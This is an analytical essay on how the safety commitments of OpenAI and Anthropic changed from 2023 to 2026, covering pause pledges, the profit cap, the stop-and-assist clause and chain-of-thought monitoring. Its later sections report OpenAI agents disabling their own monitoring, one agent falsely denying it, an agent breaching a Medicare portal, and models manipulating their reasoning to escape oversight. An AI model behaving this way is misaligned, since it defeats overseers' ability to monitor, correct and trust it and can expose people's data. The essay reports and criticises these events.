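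Anthropic has since given the clearest example. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) says the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. Anthropic released a third version in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, partly because an executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Promises of this kind had helped Anthropic come first in all three rankings. CFI's reviewers had praised the policy in particular, and their method gave them no way to foresee the change. Soares had been more sceptical, but he too had used the policy to break a near tie.

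In October 2023, Anthropic was the only one of the six with a published policy of this kind. The other five have since published one. Soares found these written promises inadequate, but GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. MIRI remains critical of them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 newsletter by Stewart and Bensinger, points to an article in which Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer argue that the companies' frameworks have dangerous gaps and reflect systematic overconfidence.

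### Courage and candour

Soares had decided by March 2023 that he had been too soft with Altman. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he extended the lesson to everyone who worries about AI, especially those who work in policy. He used "courage" to mean naming the main danger plainly, which people can do politely. He thought listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, and that people who fear extinction but talk about lesser dangers sound "fishy".

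Soares's main example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were still discussing AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He thought that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admitted that both he and his friend could interpret the same events as support for what they already believed.

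His newer evidence came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That result is striking for such a blunt book, but the sample is tiny, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. His friend pointed out that success in 2025 does not show that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

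A critic in the comments on *A case for courage* thought that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and he credited blunt advocates with much of the progress since. Later evidence somewhat supports the critic. Fortune (2026) compared warnings posted by two researchers who resigned, Jan Leike from OpenAI in May 2024 and Jacob Coxon from Anthropic in September 2026. It described the posts as nearly identical, but Leike's drew 6.1 million views and Coxon's more than 100 million. Both men were blunt, so the difference must come mostly from something else, most obviously timing. The comparison doesn't show how a milder warning would have done in 2026.

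Another commenter, who leans towards a 25 per cent chance of disaster, objected that some ways of stopping AI development could make matters much worse. They argued that someone who believes this can't honestly say "this should stop" without explaining what kind of stop they want. They compared the slogan to the Iranian left's call to end the Shah's regime, which was right in a sense but left open what would replace it.

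MIRI's staff have applied the same standard of candour to the companies. In 2026, following MIRI's 2025 response to OpenAI's account of its safety thinking, Bensinger assessed Anthropic in a personal capacity. He proposed judging a company by its average public statement, giving more weight to statements it displays more prominently. He thought that, by this measure, Anthropic sounded like a normal business with a responsible attitude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", but only when an interviewer asked, and in words that most people would not take to mean extinction. Amodei had also told lawmakers that long-term risks were abstract and distant, although he expected very powerful AI soon.

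This is a better test than collecting a company's most alarming quotations, but Bensinger relied on examples, as his opponents did, instead of calculating the average. He also apologized for a "sloppy" opening post that had not clearly separated Amodei's views from those of people around Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. In a separate exchange, he had thought a reviewer of Soares and Yudkowsky's book was fairly relaxed about AI takeover, though the reviewer had called the risk "enormously important". His critic in that exchange said that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine" as a claim to have a plan that guarantees it. If the critic is right, this is a serious weakness in an organization that assesses other people's plans.

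Some Anthropic employees now speak much as Bensinger wanted the company to. After Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Yudkowsky had guessed in December 2022.

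## How readers reacted and what OpenAI did afterwards

Altman does not appear to have replied to Soares publicly. Some readers did, and one thought Soares was partly responsible for Altman's silence. This reader asked whether Soares had told Altman that he wanted a discussion or had only hoped for one, in which case Altman may not have realized it. The reader recommended asking questions, even ones as simple as "what do you think?", and offering ready-made edits, which a busy author can accept more easily than comments.

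The criticism is partly fair, because none of Soares's comments on the draft contains a question and he rarely offered replacement wording. But he did ask Altman to spell out when OpenAI would change its plans, and OpenAI responded only by adding three words that narrowed the promise.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Soares's post found it inspiring that Altman had invited criticism at all, and wished the meat industry would consult animal charities before opening factory farms. Another found Altman frighteningly blasé. This reader didn't think the size of the potential benefits was a rational argument for pressing on, and thought some of the loftier lines could have come from a dystopian novel.

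A third reader took the sentence about changing plans to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop continuous deployment if things went badly. Altman had promised only to "significantly change" the plans, which could mean stopping, releasing models more slowly, or releasing them to fewer customers. The sentence was too vague, as Soares said, if a sympathetic reader could find a promise to stop in it.

The reader who found Altman blasé also wondered whether people at leading AI companies should be prominent in public debate about safety. The reader thought oil companies should have almost no influence over climate policy. Someone replied that companies are easier to persuade if they can explain their thinking, and that people accused of doing something dangerous are sometimes right, as with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The first reader accepted the point but hoped that independent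 experts, not Monsanto, had won those arguments. AI companies are hard to keep out of the safety debate because they provide much of the evidence about how their best models behave.

In 2024, people on the same forum discussed Altman's published thanks to his reviewers. One thought Altman had overstated his relationship with Soares, since the two had never had a real discussion. This person also suspected that Soares had published because Altman was pretending to be on better terms with his critics than he was, but admitted this could be wrong and called the matter minor. That suspicion infers a lot from one line of thanks, and Soares gave a different reason for publishing. Another participant could not tell whether Altman believed what he had written, had written it under pressure or had put his name to someone else's work.

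### Alexander's critique

Two days before Soares published his comments, the blogger Scott Alexander made a different complaint in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, which compared OpenAI to an oil company. Soares went through Altman's claims and marked the ones he thought wrong. Alexander was more willing to accept OpenAI's promises, but asked why it would only start being careful later.

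Alexander argued that even harmless chatbots do damage, because they bring dangerous AI closer. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By March 2023 they expected it in 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted. He also pointed out that a company that really wanted society to adjust gradually would wait after each release until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from the system. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

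Alexander then tried to work out OpenAI's best defence. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, a lead they can use only once, by slowing down. If they slow down now, researchers get two extra years to study how to stop chatbots saying bad words. If they wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers get two extra years with the systems that matter, so the careful developers should go at full speed until then. Moving fast might also mean that the first frightening accident, such as an AI killing a few people with a drone, happens five years before the real danger instead of five months, giving governments time to react.

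Alexander doubted that anyone had such a lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and small startups had quickly matched its image generator. The defence also requires companies to choose caution over profit just when their products are most valuable. Some readers were harsher. One commenter on Akash's post linking to the essay, *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, wrote that the AI companies were themselves the extinction risk and that effective altruists should treat them accordingly. Alexander advised thanking OpenAI for its commitments and trying to hold it to them.

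### The profit cap

Soares had called the cap on shareholders' returns "rad". OpenAI explained in 2023 that the cap removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors can earn at most $100 billion and have already earned it. If OpenAI then released a reckless product that brought in another $1 trillion, the investors would gain nothing because the excess would go to the nonprofit, whereas without a cap they would share it.

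Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would remove the cap. In a letter to staff published by OpenAI (2025), he wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many. Fortune (2025) reported that he also wanted easier access to capital. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake in the company now holds ordinary stock, which rises in value with the business. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent.

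Altman's explanation addresses only part of the 2023 argument. If there are many AGI companies, a single company is less likely to end up with most of the world's wealth, so there is less need for a rule about sharing it. But competition doesn't reduce a company's temptation to release something dangerous, and probably increases it.

The new structure may also have given the nonprofit a reason to hurry, because it will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, warns in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this could bias the nonprofit towards speed when the public needs caution. The nonprofit has at least gained resources it can use soon. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health and to technical work on making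 society more resilient to AI.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also won some protections. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On paper, these protections are stronger than a profit cap, which weakens the profit motive but can't stop a release.

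How well it works depends on the directors. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Shareholders with a two-thirds majority can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year. Not For Private Gain considers the outcome much better than OpenAI's original proposal but worse than the structure it replaced. It also complains that OpenAI has not published a full account of the committee's powers.

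### The stop-and-assist clause

Soares thought OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it was "really cool". Alexander called the clause a great start but asked who would decide whether a project had a better-than-even chance of success, what counted as AGI and which rivals were safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer triggers and set a reminder to check on this in March 2024. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with no firmer trigger.

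Altman left the clause out of *Our principles* in April 2026, but Desmarais went too far in concluding from this that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Under its agreement with California, the company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions". But as Not For Private Gain points out, the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

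In the new document, Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter's promise in that it could apply even if no rival were ahead, but the Charter is more specific, giving an example of a trigger and naming something OpenAI would give up. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but did not say whether the older promise still stands.

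OpenAI could probably keep the clause forever without having to act on it. The clause applies only if a rival comes close to AGI "before we do", so OpenAI can say that nobody qualifies as long as it thinks it is level or ahead. If there are now many great AGI companies, as Altman wrote in 2025, it is also unclear which one OpenAI would help.

### The ratio of safety to capability progress

Soares's influence is clearest in Altman's sentence about raising this ratio. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power, a commitment outsiders could measure. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen sources, reported that the team's total computing budget never came close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever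 and Jan Leike, resigned.

The promise was also unclear. Quartz reported a complaint that OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year. Either way, OpenAI had promised a level of spending, which would not guarantee any particular ratio.

OpenAI broke up another team in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. This is weaker evidence than the team's name suggests, because its job was to promote the company's mission, and its seven members moved to other teams.

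The best evidence about results comes from *An Alien Mind*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that GPT-6 Astra, which the company had just released, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also gave a fuller account of alignment than the definition Altman had deleted in 2023. He treats following users' intentions as part of goal alignment. He distinguishes this from value alignment, which means acting on good principles even when instructions conflict, the situation is unfamiliar or nobody is watching. He considers value alignment more important in the long term, which is much closer to what Soares was asking for.

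But Pachocki warned that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough, and that OpenAI's main method of checking its models is getting weaker. The method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out while working on a problem. OpenAI rewards good results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gave three reasons why this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down.

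Meanwhile, capabilities research has sped up. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Agents had taken over so much troubleshooting that several teams stopped holding office hours for it, though people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI has not shown that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress is rising, and for monitoring it is probably falling.

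### Growing caution

When Altman promised that OpenAI would become more cautious, Soares replied that it needed to do so faster and more thoroughly than it had until then. There is some good evidence that the company has become more careful. It has published the Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that reviewers found missing in October 2023. By mid-October 2026, it had also disclosed 19 embarrassing cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

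*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, which suggests that it cares about more than its image, but it has not always disclosed problems promptly. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

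OpenAI has also made some sacrifices. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported that the company had ruled out a stock-market listing that year because of concerns about AI safety. In September 2026, Altman backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei thought that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had since sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, citing these public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement.

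However, Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, noted that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. This matters less than it might seem, since the Charter still commits the company to building "safe and beneficial AGI".

The doubts of OpenAI's own staff matter more. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

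Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from some dangers, but it would undo much of Altman's case for continuous deployment, which depends on people getting used to each model before a stronger one exists. In 2023, Alexander thought OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it was not doing a lot of research in secret and then releasing it all at once. That would no longer be true if OpenAI kept its best models inside the company.

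### Pachocki's promise

Pachocki expects AI to drive more and more of its own development in the next few years, and worries that nobody is prepared. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wrote that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

Pachocki's promise is stronger than the one Altman made in 2023, because it covers the scaling that produces models rather than only their release, and because OpenAI would not wait for its rivals to do the same. But it still has no stated condition, since Pachocki did not say what evidence would show a need to slow down or who would decide. "Maximum speed" is also loose, because a company that slows down by a tenth is no longer at maximum speed.

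A real condition might be that OpenAI plants 1,000 harmful actions in test runs and, if its monitors miss more than ten, trains no larger model until the monitors improve (the numbers are invented). The company evidently has some measurements, since Pachocki cited evaluations showing that monitoring was becoming less reliable. He did not say how unreliable it would have to get before OpenAI stopped.

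Pachocki wants policies such as the Preparedness Framework to develop into mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes for voluntary slowdowns, and OpenAI itself decides when one is needed.

Pachocki's argument about defence makes that decision harder to predict. He thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for protection against other AI systems. OpenAI could therefore respond to evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous by either stopping or speeding up. Pachocki warned against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, but did not explain how OpenAI should choose.

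In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the essay an excellent warning and wished more of OpenAI's communications were like it. He also observed that the company was not trying to avoid AI that improves itself. Pachocki had written that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but prioritized self-improvement and automated alignment research, whereas Mowshowitz would have preferred the focus on mathematics.

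Altman was still discussing how the race might end in October 2026, when he described three proposals to employees. In one, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips used to train and run AI), according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the following month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. That is closer to a condition than anything in Pachocki's essay, because the safeguards have to come first, but it depends on other companies agreeing, while Pachocki promised that OpenAI would stop alone.
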